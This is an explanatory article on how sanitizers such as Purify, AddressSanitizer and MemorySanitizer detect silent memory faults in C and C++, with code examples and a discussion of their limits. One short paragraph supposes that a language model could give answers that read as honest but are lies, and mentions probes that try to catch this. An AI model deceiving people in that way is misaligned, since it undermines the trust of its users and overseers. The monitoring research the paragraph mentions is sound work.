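# Sanitizers: tools that make silent software faults visible, and whether probes can do the same for AI models

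## Faults that leave no visible sign

A sanitizer is a tool that adds run-time checks to a program and reports a fault when it happens, whether or not the output looks wrong. Programmers use sanitizers mainly to test software in C and C++, the usual languages for operating system kernels, browsers and other low-level software. *SoK* (Song, Lettner and colleagues, 2018), a survey of these tools, traces the need for them to a trade-off in the two languages, which give programmers speed and full control of the hardware but require them to make sure that every memory access is valid. Programmers regularly fail to do this, often with no visible effect.

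The following C program contains an error of this sort. It should print the highest of four scores.

```c
#include <stdio.h>

int main(void) {
    unsigned char scores[4] = {71, 93, 64, 80};
    unsigned char best = 0;

    for (int i = 0; i <= 4; i++)     /* should be i < 4 */
        if (scores[i] > best)
            best = scores[i];

    printf("%d\n", best);
    return 0;
}
```

The array has four elements, which C numbers from 0 to 3. The loop goes one step too far and also reads `scores[4]`, a byte just past the end of the array that belongs to some other variable, or to nothing. If the compiler translates the code without optimizing it, the program compares that byte as if it were a score. The result changes only if the byte is larger than 93. Otherwise the program prints 93, the right answer, and exits normally. This is a silent fault, an error that occurs during a run without a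 crash or visibly wrong output.

### Why an ordinary test passes

Suppose a programmer tests the program by comparing the number it prints with 93. That comparison is the test oracle, which is whatever decides whether a test run passed or failed. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. An oracle can be a table of expected values, a calculation by hand or a person looking at the screen. Here the oracle returns a pass, since the program did print 93. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls this mistake a "miss", where the tester concludes that the program worked correctly when it in fact went wrong.

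A cruder kind of test, which Barr and colleagues call an implicit oracle, needs no expected value. It relies on general knowledge, such as the fact that a crash is nearly always an error, whatever the program is for. It doesn't help here either, because the program doesn't crash.

More testing may not help. *Purify* (Hastings and Joyce, 1992) describes a fault in the Xt Intrinsics, a mature and widely used library for building graphical programs. The library kept a queue of interface elements waiting to be destroyed. To delete an element, it copied the later entries down by one place, but it calculated the number of bytes to copy as if the deleted element were always first in the queue. When the element was further along, the copy continued past the end of the queue. In the run shown in the paper, the library wrote 88 bytes past the end of a 160-byte array after the user closed a window that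 still had a dialog open.

A test suite might easily leave out that sequence of clicks. But Hastings and Joyce suppose that the testers are diligent enough to exercise all the code, including this part. The overwrite then happens during the test, but the tester still records a pass unless the damaged memory causes a visible symptom. The test has the right input but lacks an oracle that checks memory as well as output.

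### Three families of fault

Most silent faults that sanitizers look for fall into three families: bad memory accesses, uses of uninitialized memory, and other undefined behavior.

A memory access is bad if it goes to the wrong place or comes at the wrong time. Song and colleagues define a program as memory safe when each pointer reaches only the object it came from, and only while that object exists. Reading `scores[4]` is an out-of-bounds access, which goes to the wrong place. A use after free comes at the wrong time:

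```c
int *p = malloc(sizeof *p);
*p = 5;
free(p);
printf("%d\n", *p);    /* p still holds the old address */
```

Calling `free` releases the memory for reuse, but the pointer `p` still holds the old address, and the language doesn't stop the program from using it.

Uninitialized memory is memory that the program may use but has not yet filled:

```c
int total;             /* no starting value */
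total = total + 5;
printf("%d\n", total);
```

The variable `total` starts with whatever value its memory location last held. If that value is zero, the program prints 5, as the programmer expected.

The remaining family needs a definition first. Undefined behavior is an operation for which the C or C++ standard sets no requirements, so that the compiler may assume it never happens. Out-of-bounds accesses, uses after free and most uses of uninitialized values are all undefined behavior too, but the term covers a good deal more. The standard example is signed integer overflow:

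```c
int x = INT_MAX;       /* the largest value an int can hold */
x = x + 1;             /* undefined */
```

C leaves the result of an out-of-bounds write undefined mostly to keep the language fast and simple, according to Svoboda's *Undefined Behavior in the C Programming Language*, a draft for the standards committee's study group on undefined behavior. To define the result, C would have to require a range check on every array access and keep track of the size of every array. Many people instead attribute the omission to oversight or disagreement in the committee, which the draft calls a misconception.

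The compiler can also produce faster code by assuming that signed integers never overflow. In `(x * 4) / 4`, for example, it can cancel the two operations and leave `x` unchanged. If `x` is an unsigned 32-bit integer, the compiler has to keep both operations, because C defines overflow as wrapping around to zero. An `x` of 2,000,000,000 therefore comes out as 926,258,176.

The same assumption can lead a compiler to delete a safety check. Svoboda describes a programmer who tries to guard against overflow by writing `if (x + 1 > x)` before adding one to `x`. If overflow never happens, the condition is always true, so many compilers remove the test. They often do this only at higher optimization levels, while programmers tend to develop and debug at lower ones. The guard then works in every build the programmer tries but is missing from the build users get.

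### Harmless on one run, exploitable on another

The effect of a silent fault depends on conditions outside the faulty line of code, such as what lies next to an array or how the program has used a piece of memory since freeing it. Seward and Nethercote (2005), in *Using Valgrind to detect undefined value errors with bit-precision*, saw this with a small demonstration program that follows an uninitialized pointer. The program crashed on one system, but in another run the leftover value happened to be a usable address and the read succeeded.

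An attacker tries to create the conditions under which a silent fault does harm. One of Song and colleagues' examples is a record with room for a seven-character name, followed directly by a flag that marks the user as an administrator. The program copies eight bytes into the name. If the eighth byte is zero, the flag stays off and nobody notices. An attacker who supplies the bytes can make the last one nonzero and become an administrator. Use after free works similarly when the freed object held the address of a function. Until the program reuses the memory, the old address may still be there, and a call to it may even work. But if an attacker can get the program to store data they chose in that memory, they can control which code the call runs.

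The usual danger of uninitialized memory is a data leak. If a program fills in only half of a record but sends the whole record to a client, it also sends the old data in the other half, which may include a password or a key.

The effects of undefined behavior depend partly on the compiler. Code in a Linux kernel driver followed a pointer before checking whether it was null. Because following a null pointer is undefined, the compiler GCC treated the pointer as valid and removed the check, which let attackers gain higher privileges. Song and colleagues point out that compiler developers regularly add optimizations of this kind. A program that has been fine for years can therefore become vulnerable without any change to its source.

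Attackers often exploit these faults. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2025) ranks types of weakness by how often they appear in a catalog of exploited flaws. A kind of command injection came first with 20 entries, followed by use after free with 14 and out-of-bounds writes with 12.

### What a sanitizer adds

A sanitizer supplies the missing oracle by adding a record of state, a check and a report to the program. Purify, which Hastings and Joyce built, is a good example because its design is simple.

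The record, of a kind usually called shadow memory, holds two bits for every byte of the program's data. These bits mark the byte as unallocated, allocated but uninitialized, or allocated and initialized. When the program requests memory, Purify marks those bytes as allocated but uninitialized. The first write to a byte marks it as initialized, and freeing the memory marks it as unallocated again. Purify also places a small forbidden area, called a redzone, at each end of every block the program requests, and marks it as unallocated. An access just past the edge of a block then looks the same as an access to memory the program never had.

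Purify inserts a function call before every instruction that reads or writes memory. The call checks the state of the bytes involved. Writing to unallocated bytes is an error, and so is reading bytes that are unallocated or have no value yet.

If the check fails, Purify prints a report. For the Xt bug, the report gave the size of the overrun, the chain of function calls that led to the bad copy, and the place where the program had allocated the array. Without the tool, the programmer might have had nothing to work from but a crash much later, in unrelated code.

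These rules hold for any program and any input, so a sanitizer works even when nobody has worked out the right answer in advance. This matters a lot for fuzzers, which automatically generate large numbers of inputs and run the software on them. A fuzzer has no expected outputs to compare with, so on its own it can find only crashes and other blatant failures. Adding a sanitizer allows it to find silent faults as well.

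Exploit mitigations, which are easily confused with sanitizers, also insert checks into programs, but they do so to protect released software against attack. *AddressSanitizer* (Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, 2012) describes one example, StackGuard, which places a known value, called a canary, between a function's local variables and its return address, then checks that the value is intact when the function exits. This stops a classic attack that overwrites the return address. But StackGuard misses an overflow that stops short of the canary, and detects one that reaches it only when the function ends, which may be long after the faulty write. Purify checks every memory access. In *Memory Access Checking*, Cowan says this approach is more general but has higher overhead. He considers Purify better suited to debugging and intends StackGuard to stay on in the finished product.

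Because mitigations and sanitizers have different purposes, they should also respond differently to the same fault. If a stray write lands in unused padding and does no harm, a mitigation should let the program keep running, as its users want. A sanitizer should report the write, because the developer doesn't yet know whether an attacker could exploit it.

### False positives, false negatives and overhead

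A sanitizer is an oracle and can be wrong in the same two ways as any other. One is a false positive, a report where there is no fault. For example, C++ allows a program to copy some uninitialized values as long as nothing depends on them, and this happens whenever a program copies a partly filled record. A tool like Purify, which reports every read of uninitialized memory, will flag many of these harmless copies.

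A false negative is a fault within the tool's scope that happens but goes unreported. Hastings and Joyce give an example from their own tool, Purify. If a program requests 100 bytes and then writes to position 5000, the write may skip past the redzone and land in another valid block, so Purify doesn't report it. A fault in code that the program never reaches during the test is not a false negative, because it hasn't happened. A clean result from a sanitizer therefore applies only to the runs that somebody tried.

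Song and colleagues rank avoiding false positives as the most desirable property of a sanitizer and avoiding false negatives second, reasoning that developers want to spend as little time as possible reviewing reports. That ranking seems right for a tool meant to find bugs, but it would be a poor one for someone who wanted evidence that a program has no bugs.

Overhead is the extra time and memory a program needs when it runs with the checks. Reducing overhead often means more false negatives. Purify keeps two bits for each byte of the program's memory, which adds 25% to that memory. Hastings and Joyce considered keeping two bits for each four-byte word, which would have added only 6.25% but missed single-byte errors. They also considered two bits for every bit, which would have added 200%. They decided that tracking bytes rather than words was well worth the extra memory but tracking individual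 bits was not, so Purify can miss the use of a single uninitialized bit.

### From Purify to compiler-based tools

Purify, released in 1991, added its checks to object code, the machine code a compiler produces, so it could cover libraries whose source the programmer didn't have. Memcheck, which Seward and Nethercote presented in 2005 as part of the Valgrind framework, inserts its checks while the program runs. It tracks every bit and the program needs no preparation, but programs typically run 20 to 30 times slower under it. Both tools work on machine code, which no longer shows where one local variable ends and the next begins. In the program with the four scores, if the byte after `scores` belongs to another variable that already has a value, neither tool will report the read. A compiler still has the layout, and some earlier tools had used it. Mudflap inserted its checks during compilation,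 but it left no redzones between arrays in the same function and so missed some overflows. The compiler-based sanitizers that appeared from 2011 onwards closed this gap, beginning with AddressSanitizer, by Serebryany and colleagues, which slowed programs far less than Memcheck did.

A language model can also behave badly without any sign in its output. For instance, it can give an answer that reads as honest but that its internal state would show to be a lie. Researchers therefore try to read that internal state directly, often with small classifiers called probes. Probes, too, can miss what they are meant to find or raise false alarms.

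## How AddressSanitizer catches bad memory accesses

Like Purify, AddressSanitizer uses a shadow memory and a check before each access, but the compiler inserts the checks. A library linked into the program replaces `malloc` and `free`, maintains the shadow memory and prints the reports. Serebryany and colleagues built the tool on LLVM, the framework behind the Clang compiler. GCC and Microsoft's compiler now include it too.

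Purify also recorded whether each byte had been initialized. AddressSanitizer doesn't track this. It checks only for accesses that are out of bounds or to memory that is no longer valid, so it can keep a smaller record.

### One shadow byte for eight program bytes

AddressSanitizer divides memory into groups of eight bytes, each starting at an address that is a multiple of eight, and keeps one shadow byte per group. In practice, a group has only nine possible states, rather than the 256 it would have if each byte could be accessible or forbidden independently. `malloc` typically returns addresses that are multiples of eight, so a block starts at the beginning of a group, and any forbidden bytes in its last group come at the end. Every group therefore has k accessible bytes followed by 8 − k forbidden ones, where k runs from 0 to 8.

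| Shadow byte | State of the eight program bytes |
|---|---|
| 0 | All eight are accessible |
| 1 to 7 | Only the first 1 to 7 are accessible |
| Negative | None is accessible |

A shadow byte can hold many more negative numbers than the scheme needs, so the tool uses different ones for heap redzones, stack redzones, redzones around global variables, and freed memory. When a check fails, the byte's value shows what kind of memory the program hit. Marking memory as forbidden in this way is called poisoning it.

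To find the shadow byte for an address, the program computes

```
ShadowAddr = (Addr >> 3) + Offset
```

The shift by three bits divides the address by eight and drops the remainder, so all eight addresses in a group map to the same shadow byte. The constant `Offset` places the shadow memory in a part of the address space that is free at startup. On 32-bit Linux, the 2012 version used 0x20000000. With that offset, a block at address 0x40001000 has its first shadow byte at 0x28000200 and its second at 0x28000201.

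This simple arithmetic is a large part of why the tool is fast. Valgrind has to look up the location of its shadow memory in a table, which takes an extra memory read, while AddressSanitizer reads memory only once per check. But AddressSanitizer has to reserve an eighth of the address space. The formula also maps the shadow memory's own addresses to a region that the operating system blocks. If checked code tries to access the shadow memory, the check reads from the blocked region and the program crashes.

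The design also allows groups larger than eight bytes. With a shift of seven bits instead of three, one shadow byte would cover 128 program bytes, but every block would have to start at a multiple of 128 and have redzones at least 128 bytes long. Serebryany and colleagues tried shifts of six and seven and found that the larger redzones used more memory than the smaller shadow saved.

### The check before each access

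Before each eight-byte access, the compiler inserts a check that the shadow byte is zero. Any other value means at least one of the eight bytes is forbidden, and the program prints a report and stops.

Accesses to one, two or four bytes need a little more work, since they may fit into a group that is only partly accessible:

```c
k = *ShadowAddr;
if (k != 0 && (Addr & 7) + AccessSize > k)
    report_and_stop(Addr);
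```

The expression `Addr & 7` gives the position of the first byte within its group, from 0 to 7. Adding the access size gives how many bytes, counted from the start of the group, must be accessible. If the sum is greater than k, the access includes forbidden bytes. When k is negative, the sum is always greater, so the same comparison catches every access to a fully forbidden group.

Suppose a program requests 13 bytes. The block fills one group and the first five bytes of another, so its shadow bytes are 0 and 5. The second group covers offsets 8 to 15 from the start of the block, and accesses there turn out as follows:

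| Access | Position + size | Compared with k = 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bytes at offset 8 | 0 + 4 = 4 | Not greater | Passes |
| 1 byte at offset 12 | 4 + 1 = 5 | Not greater | Passes |
| 4 bytes at offset 12 | 4 + 4 = 8 | Greater | Reported |
| 1 byte at offset 13 | 5 + 1 = 6 | Greater | Reported |

The first byte of the read at offset 12 belongs to the block, and only the other three lie outside it. The same check catches the bad read in the program with the four scores. The array `scores` has a shadow byte of 4, and reading one byte at `scores[4]` gives 4 + 1 = 5, which is greater than 4. AddressSanitizer reports the read even though the program would have printed the right answer.

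AddressSanitizer checks a memory access before it happens, so it reports a bad write before the write damages anything. The compiler inserts these checks after most of its optimizations, which saves time because accesses it has already removed need no checks. But the optimizations can also remove a faulty access, and AddressSanitizer then can't report it in the optimized build.

### Redzones on the heap, the stack and around globals

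The check catches a bad access only if the shadow bytes mark that memory as poisoned. According to Microsoft's documentation of its own version, shadow memory starts out filled with zeros, so memory counts as accessible until something poisons it. AddressSanitizer therefore has to create redzones and poison them, which it does differently for each kind of memory.

The replacement `malloc` manages the heap, the memory that programs request while running. It reserves more than the program asked for and poisons the extra, which forms redzones around each block. Neighboring blocks share a redzone, so n blocks need n + 1 redzones. The redzone to the left of a block also holds the allocator's records, such as the block's size and the thread that requested it. In an ordinary allocator, a write just before the start of a block could corrupt such records. AddressSanitizer's check stops the write first,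 as long as the compiler has instrumented the code that makes it.

In 2012, Serebryany and colleagues used redzones of 128 bytes by default, and any access that falls within a redzone triggers a report. The current allocator sizes each redzone according to its block. According to LLVM's *asan_allocator.cpp*, a block of up to 48 bytes gets a redzone of 16 bytes, a block of 1,000 bytes gets 128, and blocks above 64,512 bytes get 2,048. This saves memory in programs that make many small allocations, but gives small blocks less protection than the 2012 default did. Users who can spare the memory can raise the minimum with the `redzone` setting, listed in LLVM's *asan_flags.inc*.

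The stack holds the local variables of each function while it runs. Here the compiler itself adds the redzones and inserts code at the start of the function to poison them. For a function with a single array, `char a[10]`, the 2012 version lays out 96 bytes with these twelve shadow bytes, where `ff` stands for −1:

```
32-byte redzone     a and padding     32-byte redzone
ff ff ff ff         00 02 ff ff       ff ff ff ff
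```

The `00` covers the first eight elements of the array and the `02` covers the last two. Before the function returns, it sets all twelve shadow bytes back to zero, because the next function will use the same memory for its own variables. (The listing of this example in the 2012 paper computes the shadow address with a shift of 8, a misprint for 3.)

Global variables exist for the whole run, so their redzones never move. The compiler creates these redzones and passes their addresses to the library, which poisons them when the program starts.

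### Quarantine for freed memory

Redzones do not catch a use after free, where the address was once correct. Ordinary allocators make this fault hard to catch because they tend to reuse freed memory immediately for the next request of the same size, so the old pointer then points to a valid new object.

The replacement `free` therefore poisons the whole block and puts it in quarantine, a queue of freed blocks that `malloc` may not yet reuse. Any access through the old pointer then finds a negative shadow byte. Once the queue exceeds a fixed total size, the oldest blocks leave it. The limit was 256 MB in 2012, and that is still the default in LLVM's *asan_flags.cpp*, with 16 MB for systems short of memory.

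In the current allocator, a block of ordinary size stays poisoned after it leaves quarantine, until `malloc` allocates its memory again. The allocator also records in each block's header whether the block is in use or in quarantine, so it can detect when a program frees the same block twice.

A larger quarantine catches more late uses but takes up more memory. The right size depends on the program, and the defaults seem generous for at least one large program, the Chromium browser. Serebryany and colleagues found no additional bugs in it when they increased the quarantine, the redzones or the third main setting, which is how many function calls the tool records each time the program allocates or frees memory. This third setting, 30 by default, affects how informative a report is and how fast the program runs, but not which faults the tool can find. On machines with little memory, they used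 smaller quarantines and sometimes cut redzones to 32 or 64 bytes.

### Local variables that no longer exist

Local variables can also outlive their welcome, and the 2012 design didn't cover this. Here a pointer refers to a variable that exists only inside the inner braces:

```c
int *p;
{
    int v = 3;
    p = &v;
}
printf("%d\n", *p);    /* v no longer exists */
```

The program will often print 3, since nothing has overwritten the memory. Clang's current documentation calls this fault use-after-scope. *Stack-use-after-scope detector in AddressSanitizer* (Buka, 2016) describes the detection method, which requires hardly any new machinery. The compiler unpoisons the variable's shadow byte where its scope begins and poisons it again, with a value reserved for this purpose, where the scope ends.

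Buka attributes only about 15% of such bugs to code as simple as the example above. About half come from destructors, the functions that C++ runs automatically when an object is destroyed. C++ destroys local variables in the reverse order of their creation. If an object holds a pointer to a variable created after it, that variable is already gone when the object's destructor follows the pointer. No line in the program shows this happening, so the fault is hard to spot by reading the code.

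A use after return is similar, except that the whole function has finished. AddressSanitizer keeps the function's local variables in a fake stack frame, a piece of memory away from the real stack. When the function returns, the tool poisons and quarantines the fake frame, as Vyukov (2022) explains in *KASAN*, a request for the same feature in the Linux kernel's version of the tool. Poisoning the variables on the real stack would not work, because the next function call needs that memory almost at once.

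This check is on by default on Linux but not on every other system. Fake frames are also limited to roughly 11 MB per thread with the default settings. If a thread needs more, its remaining variables go on the ordinary stack without this protection.

Clang's documentation describes another check, off by default, for global variables whose starting value depends on a global in a different source file. C++ doesn't fix the order in which different files initialize their globals, so the program may read the other global before it is initialized.

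### What it misses

AddressSanitizer tests whether a program may access an address, but not whether it may do so through this particular pointer. Most of its false negatives follow from that. One of the cases that Serebryany and colleagues give is the jump over the redzone that Purify and Memcheck also miss:

```c
char *a = malloc(100);
char *b = malloc(1000);
a[500] = 0;            /* may land inside b */
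```

If position 500 falls inside `b`, its shadow byte is 0 and AddressSanitizer allows the write. The same can happen over a short distance. In the current allocator, a 13-byte block takes up 32 bytes including its redzone. If another block of the same size follows, an access at offset 32 from the start of the first block lands on the second block's first byte.

A tool can avoid this by storing the bounds of the intended object with every pointer. Song and colleagues call such tools identity-based, and tools like AddressSanitizer location-based. Identity-based tools are more precise but slower, and they tend to break when a program passes a pointer to a library that doesn't maintain the bounds. When Song and colleagues ran a standard set of benchmark programs, AddressSanitizer completed all of them and reported the known bugs. SoftBound+CETS, an identity-based tool, raised false alarms and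 failed to run many of them. For a tool meant for large existing programs, missing some jumps seems preferable to these problems.

The second case is a use after free that comes too late:

```c
char *a = malloc(1 << 20);     /* 1 MB */
free(a);
char *b = malloc(1 << 28);     /* 256 MB */
free(b);                       /* pushes a out of quarantine */
char *c = malloc(1 << 20);     /* may reuse the memory of a */
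a[0] = 0;                      /* may write into c */
```

Freeing `b` fills the entire quarantine, so the allocator may reuse `a`'s memory for `c`. The stale pointer then points to a live object, whose shadow byte is correctly 0. Few programs free 256 MB at once, but a server that runs for hours can easily free that much in small pieces between freeing a block and wrongly using it. In a program with several threads, one thread may free a block when another is about to use it, and AddressSanitizer reports the fault only if the `free` happens first in that run.

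The remaining case in the 2012 paper has a different cause, which is the way the check saves time:

```c
int *a = malloc(2 * sizeof *a);      /* bytes 0 to 7 */
int *u = (int *)((char *)a + 6);
*u = 1;                              /* writes bytes 6 to 9 */
```

Half of this write lies outside the block, but the check misses it because it reads only the shadow byte for the group where the access begins, and that group is entirely accessible. The check assumes that four-byte accesses start at multiples of four and so never straddle two groups, but this write breaks that assumption. Serebryany and colleagues considered testing the alignment of each address or using one shadow byte per program byte, but they rejected every solution they found because it slowed down ordinary accesses, which are far more common than misaligned ones. hackyboiz's *Address Sanitizer* (2025) gives practically the same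 program as one that still escapes detection, and recommends adding the `-fsanitize=alignment` option. That option belongs to another sanitizer, UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, and reports the misaligned pointer.

Overflows within a single object also go unreported. In Song and colleagues' example of the seven-character name followed by an administrator flag, the two fields fill eight bytes. The record's one shadow byte is 0, so copying eight bytes into the name passes the check. Putting a redzone between the fields would catch the overflow, but it would take a lot of memory and change the record's layout. Any library compiled with the original layout would then access the flag in the wrong place. This miss seems more serious than the unaligned one, since programmers often place a buffer next to something important in the same record.

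Finally, the compiler can add checks only to code that it compiles, so precompiled libraries and code that a program generates while running have none. AddressSanitizer's own library partly makes up for this by intercepting common functions such as `memcpy` and checking the memory they will use. Assembly code embedded in a C program is also mostly unchecked, although Song and colleagues note that the tool can recognize a few x86 instructions that move data.

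### How far "no false positives" holds

"In short, AddressSanitizer has no false positives," Serebryany and colleagues write, and then describe three kinds of unwanted report that they had to fix.

One false alarm came from load widening, an optimization in which the compiler replaces several small reads with one larger read. For example, a record might have three one-byte fields, `a`, `b` and `c`, and start at an address that is a multiple of four. To add `a` and `c`, the compiler could read four bytes at once and ignore the other two. The program was correct as written and reading the extra byte was harmless, but the record's shadow byte was 3, so the check reported an error because 0 + 4 > 3. The fix was to turn off this optimization where the wider read would cross the end of an object.

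Another involved `clone`, a Linux system call that starts a new process, which can share its parent's memory. The new process would call a function, which poisoned its redzones on the stack, and then call `exit` or `exec`. Because those calls never return, the function never reached the code that clears the redzones. When the parent later used the same memory, AddressSanitizer reported an error. The tool now clears the poison from the whole stack before any call that doesn't return.

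Both were clear false positives. The third kind came from reads that the programmer had intended, such as those in low-level code that scans the stack from one address to another, across the variables of several functions. C doesn't permit such reads, so it is debatable whether these reports were false. Programmers can exempt a function by adding an attribute to it, which was needed only once in Chromium.

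The `clone` problem later came back in another form. AddressSanitizer has to unpoison the stack before a call that never returns, and it recognized such calls by an attribute that the compiler attaches to them. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer removes that attribute, so when both tools were on, the stack stayed poisoned and false alarms followed. LLVM fixed this by changing Clang to insert the unpoisoning step itself. Changes elsewhere in the compiler can therefore make AddressSanitizer produce false positives, despite the claim that it has none.

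A more lasting exception concerns containers such as the C++ `std::vector`, a list that grows as the program adds elements. A vector usually reserves more memory than it needs, and the allocator marks the whole block as accessible. By default, AddressSanitizer therefore misses faulty accesses that fall beyond the last element but inside the reserved memory (Microsoft, 2023). Container developers can fix this by adding calls that poison the unused part and update the shadow memory whenever the container's size changes.

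These calls work only if every part of the program makes them. Suppose a library compiled without AddressSanitizer adds an element to a vector. The library doesn't update the shadow memory, so AddressSanitizer reports an error when the main program reads the new element, even though the read is valid. Partial instrumentation can therefore cause additional false positives for containers, though Song and colleagues had said it caused none and counted this among the tool's strengths. LLVM's *Document define to disable container overflow checks at compile time* (2025) added a warning about this to the documentation.

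Clang's documentation now states that AddressSanitizer "does not produce false alarms", but also calls the container check "prone to false positives". These statements are consistent if the first refers only to the basic checks on heap, stack and global memory, where the known false alarms have come from compiler conflicts that developers could fix. A programmer should assume that a report from those checks is real. If the report concerns a container, it makes sense to check first whether the whole program was built with AddressSanitizer. The setting `detect_container_overflow=0` turns off only the container check.

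## How MemorySanitizer catches uses of uninitialized memory

MemorySanitizer is LLVM's tool for finding uses of uninitialized memory, which AddressSanitizer doesn't look for. *MemorySanitizer* (Stepanov and Serebryany, 2015) describes the tool's design.

Reporting every read of uninitialized memory, as Purify does, would flag many harmless copies like this one:

```c
struct item {
    char kind;        /* 1 byte, then 3 bytes of padding */
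    int  price;       /* 4 bytes */
};

struct item a, b;
a.kind = 'x';
a.price = 40;
b = a;                /* may copy all 8 bytes at once */
```

Compilers usually place a four-byte integer at an address that is a multiple of four, which leaves three unused bytes after `kind`. The program never writes to this padding. The compiled code may copy all eight bytes of the record in one step, because that is faster than copying the fields separately. The copy then reads three uninitialized bytes, but this is not a bug.

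Machine code contains many more reads like this. *QMSan* (Marini, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025) reports 213 harmless reads of uninitialized memory in a single run of `/bin/ls`, the Linux command that lists files. Of these, 151 came from library routines that save time by reading more bytes than they need.

The C++ standard permits programs to copy uninitialized values only if they have certain character types. But existing code copies other types too, and the common compilers handle this as programmers expect. Stepanov and Serebryany concluded that any practical tool must allow these copies.

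### Waiting until the value matters

MemorySanitizer lets uninitialized data move around the program and reports it only when it could affect what the program does. The 2015 version reported it in at least three cases: when the data decided a branch, such as an `if`, when the program used it as an address, and when the program passed it to the operating system in a system call.

After the copy above, MemorySanitizer still treats the padding in `b` as uninitialized but doesn't report it. If the program later writes all eight bytes of `b` to a network connection, MemorySanitizer reports an error at the system call. This is the right time to report it, because sending uninitialized bytes is how old data leaks out of the program.

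Memcheck had already worked this way for years. Seward and Nethercote point out that checking earlier would make the cause easier to find, but would also produce pointless reports about values the program later discards. Fewer checks also make the tool faster.

MemorySanitizer now checks some values slightly earlier than it used to. According to LLVM's current documentation, *MemorySanitizer*, the tool also reports an uninitialized value when the program passes it to a function or returns it from one, which counts as undefined behavior. The tool may therefore report an argument that the function never reads. The option `-fno-sanitize-memory-param-retval` turns this check off.

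### One shadow bit for every bit

To wait in this way, the tool has to know the state of a value at the moment of use, however many copies and calculations came before. MemorySanitizer's shadow memory holds one bit for every bit of the program's memory, eight times as much as AddressSanitizer's. A shadow bit of 0 means that the program's bit is defined, and 1 means that it is undefined. ("Undefined" here means only that the bit has no proper value, which is a narrower idea than undefined behavior.)

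New memory starts with every shadow bit set to 1, except memory from `calloc`, which fills it with zeros. Freed memory becomes undefined again, so a read through an old pointer can lead to a report. But MemorySanitizer has no redzones or quarantine, and generally leaves bad accesses to AddressSanitizer. Memcheck looks for both bad accesses and uses of uninitialized memory. Stepanov and Serebryany kept the two checks in separate tools because a combined tool would also need a full-sized shadow for all the redzones and quarantined blocks.

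Finding the shadow is even simpler than in AddressSanitizer. On 64-bit Linux, the 2015 version clears one bit of the address, so the shadow of 0x7fff00001000 is at 0x3fff00001000.

Values also need a shadow while they are outside memory, in the middle of a calculation, so the compiler creates a second variable for each intermediate result to hold its shadow bits. It therefore adds code to nearly every operation in the program, whereas AddressSanitizer adds code only to memory accesses. This is partly why programs run about 2.5 times slower with MemorySanitizer.

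### How undefined bits spread

For each operation, the added code works out which bits of the result are undefined. These are four of the rules in the 2015 paper, with `x` and `y` for the inputs, `r` for the result and a prime for the shadow of each:

```
r = x           r' = x'
r = constant    r' = 0
r = x & y       r' = (x' & y') | (x & y') | (x' & y)
r = x + y       r' = x' | y'
```

A copy takes the shadow bits along with the data. Constants are always defined.

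The rule for `&`, bitwise AND, depends on the data as well as the shadows. AND gives 0 whenever either input bit is 0, so if one bit is a defined 0, the result is a defined 0 even if the other bit is undefined. A result bit is undefined only if both input bits are undefined, or if one is undefined and the other is 1. The formula's three terms cover these cases.

Suppose the low four bits of a byte `x` are undefined, and the program ANDs it with 0xF0:

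```
              Data         Shadow
x             1010 ????    0000 1111
y = 0xF0      1111 0000    0000 0000
r = x & y     1010 0000    0000 0000
```

Because `y'` is zero, the first two terms are zero. The third is `0000 1111 & 1111 0000`, which is also zero. All eight bits of `r` are defined, so the program can branch on `r` without a report. If the program used 0x0C instead, the third term would be `0000 1111 & 0000 1100`, which is `0000 1100`. Two bits of `r` would be undefined, and `if (r)` would trigger a report.

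Programs often use AND like this to extract one field from a byte that holds several. The other fields may not have values yet, so a tool that tracked whole bytes would either raise a false alarm here or miss real faults. Programs also use shifts to extract fields, and MemorySanitizer shifts the shadow bits by the same distance as the data. If any bit of the shift distance is undefined, MemorySanitizer treats the whole result as undefined.

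For addition, a result bit is undefined if the bit in the same position is undefined in either input. An earlier example declared `total` without a starting value, added 5 and printed the result. All 32 shadow bits of `total` are 1 before and after the addition. MemorySanitizer reports the fault when the program passes `total` to `printf`, even if the program would have printed 5.

### Where the rules approximate

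The addition rule ignores carries. Suppose only the lowest bit of `x` is undefined and the others are 0, so that `x` is either 0 or 1. Then `x + 1` is 1 or 2 (binary 01 or 10), so both of its low bits depend on the undefined bit, but the rule marks only the lowest as undefined. If a program branches on `(x + 1) & 2`, it uses an uninitialized value and MemorySanitizer doesn't report it, which is a false negative.

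Stepanov and Serebryany considered exact tracking of carries too slow. They required only that defined inputs give a defined result, and that if an undefined input bit affects the result, at least one bit of the result is marked undefined, though it may not be the bit the program later tests.

Memcheck errs in the other direction, marking every bit from the lowest undefined one upwards as undefined. It would catch this fault, but it would also raise a false alarm if the program tested the eighth bit of `x + 1`, which no carry can reach. Seward and Nethercote encountered this problem with fast string routines in the GNU C library, which rely on exactly how carries behave. Memcheck replaces those routines with simpler ones.

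Comparisons also caused problems at first, because MemorySanitizer treated the result of a greater-than or less-than test as undefined if either side had any undefined bits. This led to a false alarm in a correct function that returned whether a five-bit field was nonzero. The field shared a byte with an uninitialized three-bit field. LLVM had turned the function's test into a check that the whole byte was greater than 7, which gives the same answer because the uninitialized field takes up the three lowest bits.

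The exact rule computes the byte's smallest and largest possible values by setting all its undefined bits to 0 and then to 1. If the five-bit field holds 2, the byte is between 16 and 23, so it is always greater than 7. If the field holds 0, the byte is between 0 and 7, so it is never greater than 7. The result of the comparison is defined in both cases.

Using this rule for every such comparison slowed benchmark programs by up to 50%, so MemorySanitizer uses it only if one side is a constant. According to Stepanov and Serebryany, this covers all the cases that compilers create by optimization. The tool can still raise a false alarm when a programmer compares two partly undefined variables. For multiplication, MemorySanitizer usually applies the rule for addition, but if a program multiplies by a constant such as 8, the tool takes into account that the three lowest bits of the result must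 be 0.

MemorySanitizer also tracks atomic operations, which threads use to share a variable safely, only approximately. Updating the data and its shadow in a single step would require a lock, which would slow the program considerably. Instead, the tool marks the memory as defined just before each atomic store, even if the stored value is undefined. It therefore misses some faults, but the timing of the threads can't cause a false alarm.

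### Tracing a value to its origin

MemorySanitizer reports an uninitialized value only when it could affect the program's behavior, which may be far from the mistake. The mistake is also harder to point to than an overflow, because it is a missing write rather than a faulty instruction.

The Valgrind manual gives an example program that passes an uninitialized integer to `printf`. Memcheck's report points to a conditional jump inside the C library, in the code that turns numbers into text. In this program the chain of function calls leads back to the right line, but in a larger one the value may pass through several data structures before Memcheck reports an error, and the function that should have set it may have finished long ago.

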